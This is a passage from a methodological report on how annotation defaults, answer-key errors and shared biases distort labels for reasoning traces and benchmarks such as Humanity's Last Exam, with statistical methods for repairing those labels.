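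Shang and colleagues also found a large difference. Their five AI judges matched the human labels 76.5% of the time overall, but 97.7% of the time when the judges were unanimous. The 76.5% excludes some unsettled items. The question about recognising risk, on which people agreed least, lost the most items (16 of 82, compared with one of 161 for the question about actions).

Projects that discard disputed traces should at least report how many they drop for each kind of label. They could also keep these traces as a separate test set, with all the annotators' labels. A monitor that names one of two defensible steps would then get some credit, and users could see whether its score depends on the easy cases.

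### Agreement without checking the argument

Annotators can also agree because they use the same shortcut. In the physics study's final standard, all 83 traces with a wrong answer contain an error, as do 24 of the 154 with a right answer. Suppose two annotators checked only the final answer and reported an error whenever it differed from the reference. They would agree with each other perfectly and match the standard on 213 of the 237 traces, or 90%, but they would miss the errors in all 24 flawed traces with a right answer.

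The AI monitors' results suggest that access to the correct answer can lead a grader to judge a trace by its final answer. Giving the monitors the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer traces they flagged by 30 percentage points. On the 24 traces with right answers and hidden errors, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, though this could be due to chance. People may behave differently, but Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that they built their standard with access to the answers, which may have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss. Projects could test for this by reporting agreement about errors separately for traces with right answers.

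Missing evidence can produce the same kind of agreement. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had people judge whether a language model's statements were faithful to a collection of news articles, a task related to checking whether a reasoning step follows from its source. Four hired annotators had 9 or 10 articles for each statement, while one of the researchers had all 1,479. For 13% of the statements, the smaller set wasn't enough to settle the question. Under the guidelines, a statement is "not fully supported" if the source doesn't address it, so if the supporting article was missing from the smaller set, all four annotators could follow the guidelines and agree on the wrong label.

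Agreement figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how long annotators spent. Yeadon and colleagues, Jia and Mu, and Ozeki and colleagues don't report the time per trace. Deshpande and colleagues do, but they didn't measure independent agreement. The 43.4% agreement on the exact step in the physics pilot could therefore reflect debatable errors, hurried reading or both.

The time-limit experiment proposed earlier would help distinguish these explanations if several people labelled each trace under each limit. If annotators must name a step or actively choose "none", more time should raise agreement where haste caused the disagreement, but have little effect where the error is debatable. A default of "none" would confuse the comparison, because annotators who all left the default in place without reading the step containing the error would count as agreeing.

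## What later audits found in material reviewed quickly

Humanity's Last Exam, the source of the physics questions used by Yeadon and colleagues, is a well-documented case of quick review followed by slower checks. Experts wrote each question, a reference answer (the "key") and a rationale explaining the answer, and other people reviewed them. The case is evidence about how well people check written reasoning in a few minutes, but because humans wrote the rationales, it is only indirect evidence about labels for model traces.

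### A five-minute allowance

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 public questions collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. Contributors first tried each question on several leading AI models. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

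Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, at an estimated three to five minutes each. Reviewers had to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but the instructions added that "if it would take more than 5 minutes to solve, that is okay". They made the same allowance for reviewers who lacked the knowledge to judge.

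Reviewers could take longer if they wanted, so this wasn't an enforced time limit. It worked more like a default label, because the contributor's answer stood unless a reviewer objected. Reviewers could choose "unsure" if they doubted an answer, but the numbered scores from 0 to 5 mostly measured difficulty and presentation. Someone who hadn't solved a question could still give it a 5, so the scores didn't distinguish verified answers from ones that merely looked plausible.

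At the allowed five minutes per review, 13,000 questions would take between 1,100 and 3,250 hours to review, compared with at least 13,000 hours at an hour per review. But spending an hour on each of the 2,500 questions that reached the public set would have taken only 2,500 hours.

### What FutureHouse found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. FutureHouse reported that published work contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder called these answers incorrect or misleading in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

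Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Phan and colleagues required every question to have an unambiguous answer, so the last group also fails their standard, which raises the share of faulty questions to about half.

Metacelsus quotes one of the disputed questions in a forum discussion of *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer is oganesson.

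There is a reasonable case for this answer. Oganesson is element 118, in the same column of the periodic table as helium, neon and radon. Physicists first made it in 2002, producing an atom or two at most. But its atoms decay in about a millisecond, so there was no oganesson on Earth for nearly all of that year. Chemists also predict that it would be solid at room temperature and unusually reactive, which would make it neither noble nor a gas. Anyone persuaded by these objections would probably answer "radon", the rarest naturally occurring noble gas.

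A reviewer could confirm the case for oganesson with a five-minute search. The objections take longer to find, and even then the answer depends on whether "noble gas" refers to a column of the periodic table or to chemical behaviour. With more time, a careful reviewer would probably have asked for a clearer question rather than changed the answer key. The test against AI models also favours questions like this, because a model that answers "radon" is marked wrong, which helps the question qualify.

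### The developers' reply

The benchmark's developers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, ran their own checks. The latest version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives three rates of expert disagreement:

| Rate | Questions covered | What counts as a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | The whole public set, estimated from a sample | An objection that remains after auditors, organisers and authors discuss it |
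| About 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection that remains after review by several experts and a reply from the author |
| 25% | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection from any one expert |

The 18% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 15.4% figure is based on a sample of questions that students from leading American universities solved in full. The 2026 version reports a sample of 200 questions, while the preprint by Phan and colleagues reports 300, so the margin of error is about four or five percentage points, depending on which sample size is correct.

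The developers argue that FutureHouse's method was too strict because it came close to flagging a question whenever one expert objected. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. This explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The rest could come from chance, the different mix of subjects or FutureHouse's use of published literature as the test. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm.

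The flagging rule alone can change the reported error rate severalfold. Suppose 15 of 100 questions have a wrong answer key. Each expert independently objects to a wrong key 80% of the time and to a correct key 10% of the time. The table shows the average result.

| Rule | Wrong keys flagged | Right keys flagged | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert reviews each question | 12.0 | 8.5 | 20.5% |
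| Any of three experts objects | 14.9 | 23.0 | 37.9% |
| At least two of three object | 13.4 | 2.4 | 15.8% |
| All three object | 7.7 | 0.1 | 7.8% |

The questions and the experts' abilities are the same in every row. Adding experts raises the reported rate if any objection is enough, mostly through false alarms, and lowers it if all the experts must object. The two-of-three rule comes close to the true 15% here partly by luck, because the false alarms nearly offset the wrong keys it misses.

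Discussion with the author can remove false alarms, but it can also remove valid objections if the author argues well. The true rate for biology, chemistry and health could therefore be above or below 18%.

### Faulty answers in physics

In a separate check, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers (16%, 95% confidence interval about 10% to 25%) to be incorrect or physically defective. They kept 79 questions for their main study and corrected the answers to 14 of them.

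They also dropped 11 questions during labelling for being inconsistent, loosely specified or open to more than one defensible answer. One question used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. To answer it, a solver must assume a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. If the law's exponent is −0.1, for example, the two choices give stresses that differ by 26%, so a model could be marked wrong without making a mistake.

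Of the 90 questions considered for the main study, 14 needed a new answer and 11 were unusable. The error rate is 16% counting only the corrected answers, or 28% counting the unusable questions too. Including ambiguous questions makes a large difference, as it did in FutureHouse's audit.

### How a wrong key becomes a wrong trace label

Suppose the answer key for the baker problem listed 22 instead of 24. The faulty trace described at the beginning, which subtracts 20 from 36 and gets 14, would then match the key. An annotator who trusted the key would mark the correct answer of 24 wrong in a flawless trace, then look for the step that caused the supposed error.

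Few people can spot a mistake in advanced physics, although anyone can spot one in a simple problem. Yeadon and colleagues tested how a wrong reference answer affects AI monitors by keeping each trace the same and changing only the answer presented as "known correct". When seven monitors received sound traces with a wrong reference answer, the share of traces they flagged was 58 percentage points higher than with the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step inside the argument rather than the conclusion. A wrong reference answer can therefore create a false first-error label that looks like the result of careful reading.

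The opposite mistake was just as common. When the reference answer matched a faulty trace's wrong conclusion, the monitors' flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly without a reference answer. The monitor accepted the trace in 98 of these cases when given the matching wrong answer, but in only two when given the true answer.

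These were AI models, and physicists may be less easily misled. But the experiments on suggested labels give reason to expect that people would be affected to some extent. When annotators share a wrong answer key, their labels can match because of the key, just as they can match because of a shared default. One wrong answer can also affect several labels. Yeadon and colleagues had three traces per question, so the 14 wrong answers would have affected the labelling of 42 traces if nobody had corrected them.

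*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found benchmark errors that later datasets had copied unchanged from earlier ones, along with errors caused by mechanical labelling rules. Some of these labels also end up in training data for reward models. One leading reward model's judgments matched 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests that the model had been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

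### Was the five-minute allowance to blame?

The Decoder emphasises the short reviews, whereas Ríos attributes the errors to how the developers selected questions. A question qualified only if AI models failed to give the answer in the key. This can happen because the question is hard, but also because the models are right and the key is wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. The models solve 80% of the sound questions. They match a wrong key 2% of the time, since this requires making the same mistake as the contributor. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and 49 of the 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to 20.5% before anyone reviews them.

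If models fail on a wrongly keyed question with probability a and on a sound one with probability b, the filter multiplies the odds of a wrong key by a/b. Here that is 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. Better models make the problem worse. If they solved 90% of the sound questions, 34% of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

The real filter was strict enough to have a similar effect. About 13,000 questions passed out of 70,000 attempts (19%). If questions with wrong answer keys made up 3% of the attempts and all of them passed, they would have made up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again.

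Now add the review. Suppose a quick review catches 30% of wrong keys and a thorough one catches 80%, and neither rejects a sound question. Starting from the same 1,000 submissions, the final share of wrong keys would be:

| | Quick review | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| No model filter | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Model filter | 15.3% | 4.9% |

In this example, thorough review would lower the 15.3% by about 10 percentage points, and removing the filter would lower it by about 12. These reductions add up to more than 15.3 points because either change would leave fewer errors for the other to remove. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the errors the five-minute allowance caused.

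A project with careless contributors and careful reviewers could have the same final error rate as one with careful contributors and careless reviewers, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause. If 156 of the 1,000 submissions had wrong keys and reviewers were thorough, the filter would again leave an error rate of 15.3%.

*From Small to Large* (2026) provides some direct evidence, from medical questions, that the way questions are selected can affect how many doubtful answer keys an audit finds. An AI auditor judged the keys to 612 questions without knowing how other models had answered them, and a second AI reviewer tried to defend each flagged key. The final flags covered at least 59 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, but at most 6 of the 60 that all of them had solved. Selecting questions that models fail would therefore have selected many doubtful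 keys, however long reviewers spent on them. The main weakness is that the auditor may make the same mistakes as the tested models, and no clinician had confirmed the flags.

A filter can also select questions where both the answer key and the model are right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates model errors from benchmark errors and from grader errors, such as failing to recognise a correct formula written in a different form. Phan and colleagues asked their reviewers to look out for grader errors, and this took some of the few minutes they had.

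Lack of knowledge is another possible cause. One benchmark question was about speculative decoding, in which a "draft" model proposes the next piece of text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is the ratio of the probabilities the two models give the proposed text, capped at 1. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1, but the answer key gave "less than 1" on the grounds that computer hardware introduces small numerical differences.

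*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this key because it confused a property of the method with a quirk of the hardware. Someone who knew the formula could have questioned the answer in a minute, but without that knowledge a reviewer might have accepted it even after an hour. The instructions allowed for both lack of time and lack of knowledge, so either could explain why a wrong key got through review.

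None of these audits compares reviewers who had five minutes with reviewers who had longer, and none of the audits of Humanity's Last Exam covers questions that the models solved. The developers could learn more by auditing random samples of the original attempts, the 13,000 questions that passed the filter and the final set. A much higher error rate in the filtered questions than in the original attempts would suggest that the filter favored flawed questions, and a similar rate in the final set would suggest that reviewers removed few of them. Measuring the effect of time alone would still require randomly assigned time limits.

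### Cleaned versions

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of vetted questions. The benchmark's developers ran a public programme for reporting errors, and in their 2026 paper they announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update regularly.

*HLE-Verified* covers all 2,500 questions. Zhai and colleagues combined expert reviews with repeated attempts by AI models, and internal experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. They keep the uncertain questions in the dataset, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. This is more informative than the original review scores, which didn't show which answers had been checked.

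The 73% figure includes revisions that affected only the rationale or fixed notation, so it isn't the share of original answers that were wrong. The models' scores can be used to estimate how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on those questions, but by only 10 points overall. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the text-only set. The results for most of the other models imply almost the same share.

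The increase in accuracy does not isolate the harm done by wrong keys, because clearer wording can also make a question easier. AI models also helped find and repair the faults, so some new answers may reflect mistakes that models share. The experts' final review reduces this risk, but the experts had seen the models' answers.

Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept unchanged, they judged 66% of the rationales invalid, compared with 37% of the answers. At least 29% of these questions therefore had an invalid rationale but an answer that wasn't judged invalid. Some faults were only redundant steps or formatting problems, but others were missing assumptions or false claims. Standard scoring ignores the rationale, so these faults don't change a model's result. But if a project gives annotators reference solutions, as *ProcessBench* did, an annotator could mark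 a correct step wrong because it differs from a faulty solution.

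## Repairing labels after the fact

*HLE-Verified* repaired a benchmark by having experts and AI models rework all 2,500 questions. Most annotation projects can't afford to start again, so they have to repair their labels using data they already have or can collect cheaply. The simplest repair needs only the annotation program's log. Others need a fresh sample of careful labels, several annotators per item, or someone to settle disputes.

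### Turning defaults back into missing labels

The easiest repair is to find the default labels that annotators never chose and recode them as missing. In the earlier model of annotators who run out of time, an annotator judges 600 of 1,000 steps and leaves the other 400 on the default "correct". Recoding those 400 raises sensitivity from 0.54 across all 1,000 labels to 0.90 across the remaining 600.

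A log of clicks is not enough to do this if the form preselects "correct", because an annotator who agrees doesn't have to click. A project that recoded every unclicked label would keep only the 81 flags and lose all its examples of sound reasoning. The form therefore needs a "confirm" button like the one suggested earlier for Annotrace.

Recorded times can help even when the form has a preselected answer, since nobody can read a 60-word step in two seconds. But any time cut-off will misclassify some steps. Suppose it keeps 30% of the unfinished steps, because the annotator spent a while on them without reaching a judgement, and discards 10% of the finished ones, because they were easy to judge quickly. That leaves 540 finished steps and 120 unfinished ones, and sensitivity rises only to 0.74. The cut-off should apply to flags as well, because discarding only the quick "correct" labels would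 make errors look more common than they are.

The cut-off also has to suit the task. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known image collections. Choosing a class for one object took about two seconds on average, so a three-second minimum would have thrown away much of their data. In PRM800K, a cut-off can remove whole solutions but not single steps, because the dataset records only the total time per solution.

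The labels that remain may not be representative. If an annotator finishes 600 of 1,000 steps, including only 40 of the 100 wrong ones, errors make up 6.7% of the finished steps instead of 10%. Someone needs to judge the missing steps, which can take a long time because they tend to be the hard ones. Penquitt and colleagues let annotators answer "can't solve" and collected more answers for objects that received this response. Across their project, objects with 22 answers took two and a half to three times as long as objects with 11.

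### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

If a project has no usable log, it can have annotators relabel a random sample of steps with ample time and without seeing the existing labels. It can then estimate the sensitivity and specificity of the old labels by using the new ones as the reference standard.

These two rates can correct the overall error rate. If a share p of steps is wrong, annotators flag some of those steps correctly and some sound steps by mistake:

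observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, annotators flag 8.1% of steps with a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is therefore (0.081 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.54 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.051/0.51 = 0.10. The formula also works when the default is "incorrect". Annotators then flag 48.1% of steps with a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.57, and the true rate is again (0.481 + 0.57 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.57 − 1) = 0.10.

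This restores the error rate but not the individual labels, because it shows that about 46 of the 919 unflagged steps contain an error without showing which ones. That is enough to report how often a model makes mistakes, but not to train a process reward model or score a judge on where the first error is.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. A random sample of 500 steps would contain about 50 wrong ones, so the 95% margin of error on sensitivity would be about 0.14. That uncertainty alone means the true error rate could be from 8% to 14%. Counting the errors in the sample gives 10%, plus or minus 2.6 percentage points, which is at least as precise.

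The formula is therefore most useful for later batches that nobody has relabelled. If the same annotators flag 5% of steps in the next batch, the estimated error rate is 0.02/0.51, or 3.9%. But this assumes that their sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Suppose the new traces are longer, so annotators finish only half the steps, and 10% of steps are still wrong. The annotators would flag 6.75% of steps, and the formula with the old rates would give an estimate of 7.4%. If they flagged only 2%, the formula would give a negative error rate, a clear sign that the old rates no longer apply.

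### Estimating each annotator's mistakes

If several people labelled each item, a project can estimate their error rates without any reference labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, by alternating between the two. With two labels, it works like this:

1. Start with a rough probability that each step is wrong, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
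2. Treat those probabilities as if they were right, and calculate the overall error rate p and each annotator's sensitivity s and specificity c.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each step is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(wrong) = pW / (pW + (1 − p)S)

W is the probability of the observed labels if the step is wrong. It is the product of s for each annotator who flagged the step and 1 − s for each who didn't. S is the probability of the same labels if the step is sound, calculated the same way but with 1 − c for each annotator who flagged the step and c for each who didn't.

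Suppose two of three annotators flag a step, all three have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 10% of steps are wrong. The probability of these labels is W = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the step is wrong and S = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024 if it is correct, which makes the step 79% likely to be wrong. If the annotator who didn't flag it usually misses half of all errors, the probability rises to 95%, because the missing flag is weaker evidence that the step is correct. Majority voting would label the step wrong in both cases, without distinguishing between them.

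The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. This holds in the time-out model if the steps one annotator leaves unfinished are unrelated to those the others leave unfinished. With enough data from three annotators, the method would then recover all the true values. The assumption fails if annotators leave the same steps unfinished. The table gives the results when the counts equal their averages.

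| Quantity | Unrelated steps: true and estimated | Same steps: true | Same steps: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 10% | 10% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chance that a step nobody flagged is wrong | 1.2% | 4.6% | 0.01% |

Annotators who share a default label still agree well on the errors that at least one of them flags. The method infers from this agreement that they catch nearly every error, so it treats unflagged steps as almost certainly sound.

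The method can even penalise the best annotator. Suppose one of the three finishes every step, while the other two leave the same 40% of steps on the default label, "correct". The careful annotator finds errors in steps the others never reached, and the method counts most of these as false alarms. It estimates the careful annotator's sensitivity at 0.89 and specificity at 0.91, compared with 0.92 and 0.97 for the other two. A project that used these estimates to dismiss its weakest annotator would lose its most careful one. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises the related concern that, for subjective labels, weighting annotators this way can marginalise people whose views are unusual but consistent.

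Recoding the defaults as missing labels first would solve the problem in this example, because the remaining mistakes are independent. The method also requires at least three annotators to estimate all these rates from labels alone, so it can't be used on datasets such as *SearchAuditor*, where one person labelled each trace.

### Correcting for accepted suggestions

*Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents CleverLabel, a method that corrects for people's tendency to accept a suggested label. It was developed for ambiguous images, where the aim is to learn what share of people would choose each class.

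Schmarje and colleagues compared labels that people gave with and without a suggestion. The chance of accepting a suggestion, A, rose almost in a straight line with P, the share of people who would have chosen that class unprompted:

A = δ + (m − δ)P

Here m is a maximum close to 1 (they use 0.99), and δ is the offset. *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) describes the offset as the chance that someone accepts a class they would not normally have considered. At 0 the suggestion has no influence, and at 1 people always accept it. Reversing the equation gives an estimate of the unprompted share:

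P = (A − δ) / (m − δ)

This is the rate-correction formula again, with m as the sensitivity and 1 − δ as the specificity. If 80% of annotators accept a suggestion, m is 0.99 and δ is 0.4, the corrected share is (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.99 − 0.4), or 68%. The method divides the remaining 32% among the other classes in proportion to how often annotators who rejected the suggestion chose each one. CleverLabel also blends the result with a fixed table of commonly confused classes, which helps most when there are few annotations.

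Penquitt and colleagues used the correction in their 2026 audit. At least 11 people chose a class for each object, with one class suggested. To measure the bias, the team also collected a small set of labels without suggestions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose a class when it was suggested than when there was no suggestion.

| Study | Images | Before correction | After correction |
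|---|---|---|---|
| Schmarje and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | +4.9 | +2.6 |
| | Turkeys | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| | Mouse bone | +11.8 | +9.1 |
| | Plankton | +5.7 | +4.6 |
| Penquitt and colleagues | Cityscapes (street scenes) | +6.1 | +5.5 |
| | KITTI (street scenes) | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| | Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| | COCO, animals | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| | COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 | +7.2 |

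Where labels were biased towards the suggested class, the correction removed between 9% and 65% of the bias. On KITTI, there was no such bias to remove, because people chose the suggested class slightly less often than they did without a suggestion. A project team can't tell whether its labels have this bias without collecting some labels with no suggestion shown.

The choice of offset may explain some of the weaker results. Schmarje and colleagues generally corrected with δ = 0.1 because they didn't expect projects to know the true value precisely. In their user study, the true value was about 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for turkeys, but 0.36 for mouse bone and 0.58 for plankton, the two cases where the correction removed the least.

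A correction can reduce the average bias much more than it reduces errors on individual items. On COCO's kitchen objects, the correction removed 57% of the excess for the suggested class, but the overall distance between the prompted and unprompted labels fell by only 9%. Some of that distance is chance variation between groups of annotators.

The bias correction is harder to apply to reasoning traces because they rarely have enough annotators. Schmarje and colleagues found that it began to help at around 20 annotations per image. If three people review a suggested first-error label and all accept it, the formula leaves the acceptance share at 100% whatever the offset, even if the suggestion is wrong. The correction also aims to recover what people would have chosen without a suggestion, so it does not catch errors in the trace that they would have missed anyway.

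Schmarje and colleagues recommend against showing annotators suggested labels if bias is unacceptable and the suggestions make annotation less than about three times as fast. By that rule, most projects that label reasoning steps should avoid them, since annotators spend nearly all their time reading and checking the steps rather than entering labels.

### Tracking a shared bias

JABER, the method by Yang and colleagues, jointly estimates whether the current label is right and whether a bias is pushing annotators towards it. It keeps a probability for each combination and updates them all after every judgement. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, counting later steps as well as the next one. It can accept the label, have someone inspect it, obtain a new label, send the item to arbitration, or leave it unresolved.

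Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and there is a separate 30% chance that a shared bias favours it. Without the bias, each inspector supports a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With it, they support a wrong label 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model by Yang and colleagues.

If five inspectors in a row support the label, a method that treats their judgements as independent gives a 99.96% probability that it is right. JABER gives only 92%, because a shared bias would also explain the agreement. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, JABER's probability settles at about 84% as inspections continue. Obtaining a new label can still help if the bias affects that task differently. For a reasoning trace, this might mean asking someone to find the first error and record it on a blank form, instead of asking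 whether the existing label, "step 3", is right.

Yang and colleagues tested the method mostly on data simulated from their own model. Across 25 settings, its expected cost, which includes penalties for wrong labels, was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that tracked the label and the bias separately. In another simulation with high penalties for errors, planning several actions ahead lowered the expected cost by 10% compared with planning one action ahead.

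They also ran a small test with language models as judges, using 40 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Eight of the starting labels were wrong. To create a shared bias, they gave the inspecting and relabelling models the same background text, which could be misleading. JABER produced no wrong final labels, while a version that ignored the bias produced one and a single cheap relabelling produced three. But the version that tracked label and bias separately also produced none, and it cost only about 3% more. With 40 claims, zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

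JABER does not always do better than the alternatives. When the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels in the FEVER test, JABER cost 19% more than the version with separate tracking. On a set of health questions where a reliable new label was cheap, relabelling everything immediately worked as well as JABER.

The most useful result for annotation projects may come from LLMBar, a collection of judgements about which of two model responses is better. In its adversarial part, later judgements agreed with right starting labels 68.8% of the time and with wrong ones 68.5% of the time, so even a large number of further judgements of that kind would give a project almost no information about which labels are right.

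No test used human judgements of reasoning traces. The method also handles only two labels, so it would suit judging whether a solution is sound better than finding the first wrong step. Projects would need some items with known answers to estimate how strongly the bias affects each action.

### Settling disputes without knowing who said what

Adjudication can repair individual labels. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the lead author settled the labels for 42 of the 237 traces without knowing which label came from a physicist and which from the debate between AI models. Hiding the source keeps an adjudicator from automatically favouring physicists over models or models over physicists.

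However, the adjudicator wasn't fully independent of the two sides. The lead author consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, newer relatives of the two models that had produced the AI labels. If related models make similar mistakes, this advice would tend to favour the AI labels, even though they weren't marked as such. Fable 5, which was later one of the monitors under test, also accidentally gave advice on about three disputed traces. Leaving Fable 5 out didn't change the main results.

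The lead author decided 16 of the 24 labels used to estimate how well monitors catch reasoning errors in traces with right answers, so that estimate depends directly on those decisions. The experiment that gave monitors a false reference answer doesn't, because its main comparison used traces with wrong answers, and the physicists and models rarely disagreed about whether a final answer was correct. A second physicist could have independently labelled all 24 traces with a small fraction of the project's total work.

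Mixing in some undisputed items, without marking them, would let an adjudicator catch some of the mistakes that both sides made. In the earlier example with two annotators who leave the same steps unfinished, 888 of the 1,000 steps have no flag from either annotator, and about 41 of those contain an error. A careful adjudicator who checked 200 of the 888 at random would find about nine missed errors, which would reveal the problem but leave about 32 errors uncorrected.

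### Using models to find suspect labels

Random checks are inefficient when missed errors are rare, so some researchers use models to choose which labels to review. Chochlakis and colleagues give a language model several labelled examples, including the item under review with its current label, and then ask it to label that item. The model only has to copy the answer. If it gives a different one, they treat the original label as suspect and propose the model's answer as a replacement.

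The researchers tested the method on labels for emotions, moral values and harmful language. With the more capable models, it kept most of the original labels but rejected many random ones, and the replacements were closer to the originals than the random labels were. Weaker models often copied whatever label they were given, even a random one. Smaller classifiers also performed better on the corrected data. Where the researchers corrected the test labels too, some of that gain may have come only from the labels becoming easier for a model to predict.

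Random labels are much easier to reject than plausible mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues tested several automatic detectors on real errors in image labels, and found that methods that did well on artificial errors did poorly on real ones. The best simple approach listed objects that a detection model had found but the annotators hadn't marked, and ranked them by the model's confidence. On COCO, at its best setting, it found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of its suggestions were real errors, so reviewers would have to check between two and three suggestions for each real error.

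Most of those errors were omissions. The audit found 16,219 objects missing from the COCO labels and only 254 with the wrong class, although some of the omissions reflect COCO's practice of drawing one box around a crowd. An unmarked object is treated as background by default, much as a reasoning step is treated as correct if nobody flags its error. Penquitt and colleagues had three annotators in turn look for anything still unmarked. Together with later expert checks, this reduced the share of missed objects on COCO from 13.1% to 6.1%. Projects with step labels could ask a new annotator to look only for errors that earlier annotators had missed.

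A model that reviews labels can introduce a second shared bias. If the same model, or a closely related one, suggested the original labels, the reviewer may repeat those mistakes, and its agreement will look like confirmation. Showing it the current label adds to the risk. The false-answer experiment by Yeadon and colleagues suggests that using a stronger model doesn't solve this. Without a reference answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the faulty traces and Fable 5 flagged 83%. When the researchers presented each trace's wrong answer as correct, these figures fell to 27% and 19%.

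A safer procedure is to have a model from a different family label the trace without seeing the existing label, then send disagreements to a person who sees neither label. A random sample of agreements should go to the same person, because the model and the annotators may have missed the same error.

### What uncorrected labels cost a reward model

Some label errors may do little harm in training, so not all of them may be worth repairing. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *ReasoningFlow*, tested the effect of label errors by randomly flipping step labels in PRM800K. They varied both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step within those solutions.

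They then trained two kinds of process reward model. A discriminative model directly outputs a score for each step, while a generative model first writes out a check of the solution, with a verdict on each step. They tested how well both could tell whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were right. The discriminative models were highly sensitive to the flipped labels, and the generative models were much less so. The paper plots these results without stating the values.

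One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues filtered the generative models' training data. Another language model wrote the checks, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. If they flipped the labels before this filtering, many of the examples with flipped labels would have dropped out, because a competent check would disagree with the label. The filter would protect less against subtle errors that both the annotator and the checking model had missed.

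When step labels are very noisy, the researchers recommend outcome reward models, which learn only from whether the final answer is right. They also argue that mistakes in step scores accumulate over long solutions. For example, if a model wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject a solution, it accepts 82% of sound ten-step solutions but only 45% of 40-step ones. But switching to an outcome reward model gives up one purpose of step labels, which is to teach a model that an argument can be faulty even when its answer is right.

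Randomly flipping labels is a poor way to simulate the errors that a default label produces. For example, if 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong and an annotator makes no mistakes on the steps they finish, leaving 40% of the steps on "correct" produces 40 wrong labels, for 96% accuracy. All 40 are missed errors. Flipping 4% of the labels at random instead gives the same accuracy, but on average 36 of the 40 wrong labels are false alarms and only four are missed errors.

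The two kinds of labelling error also affect a reward model differently. Suppose the model has enough data to learn exactly how often annotators flag each kind of step. Random flips pull all its error probabilities towards 50%, but a step that is more likely wrong than right stays above 50%. If annotators finish only 60% of steps and the rest default to "correct", the model learns error probabilities that are 60% of the true ones. It would then give a step with an 80% chance of being wrong a probability of 48%, and pass it at the usual cut-off of 50%.

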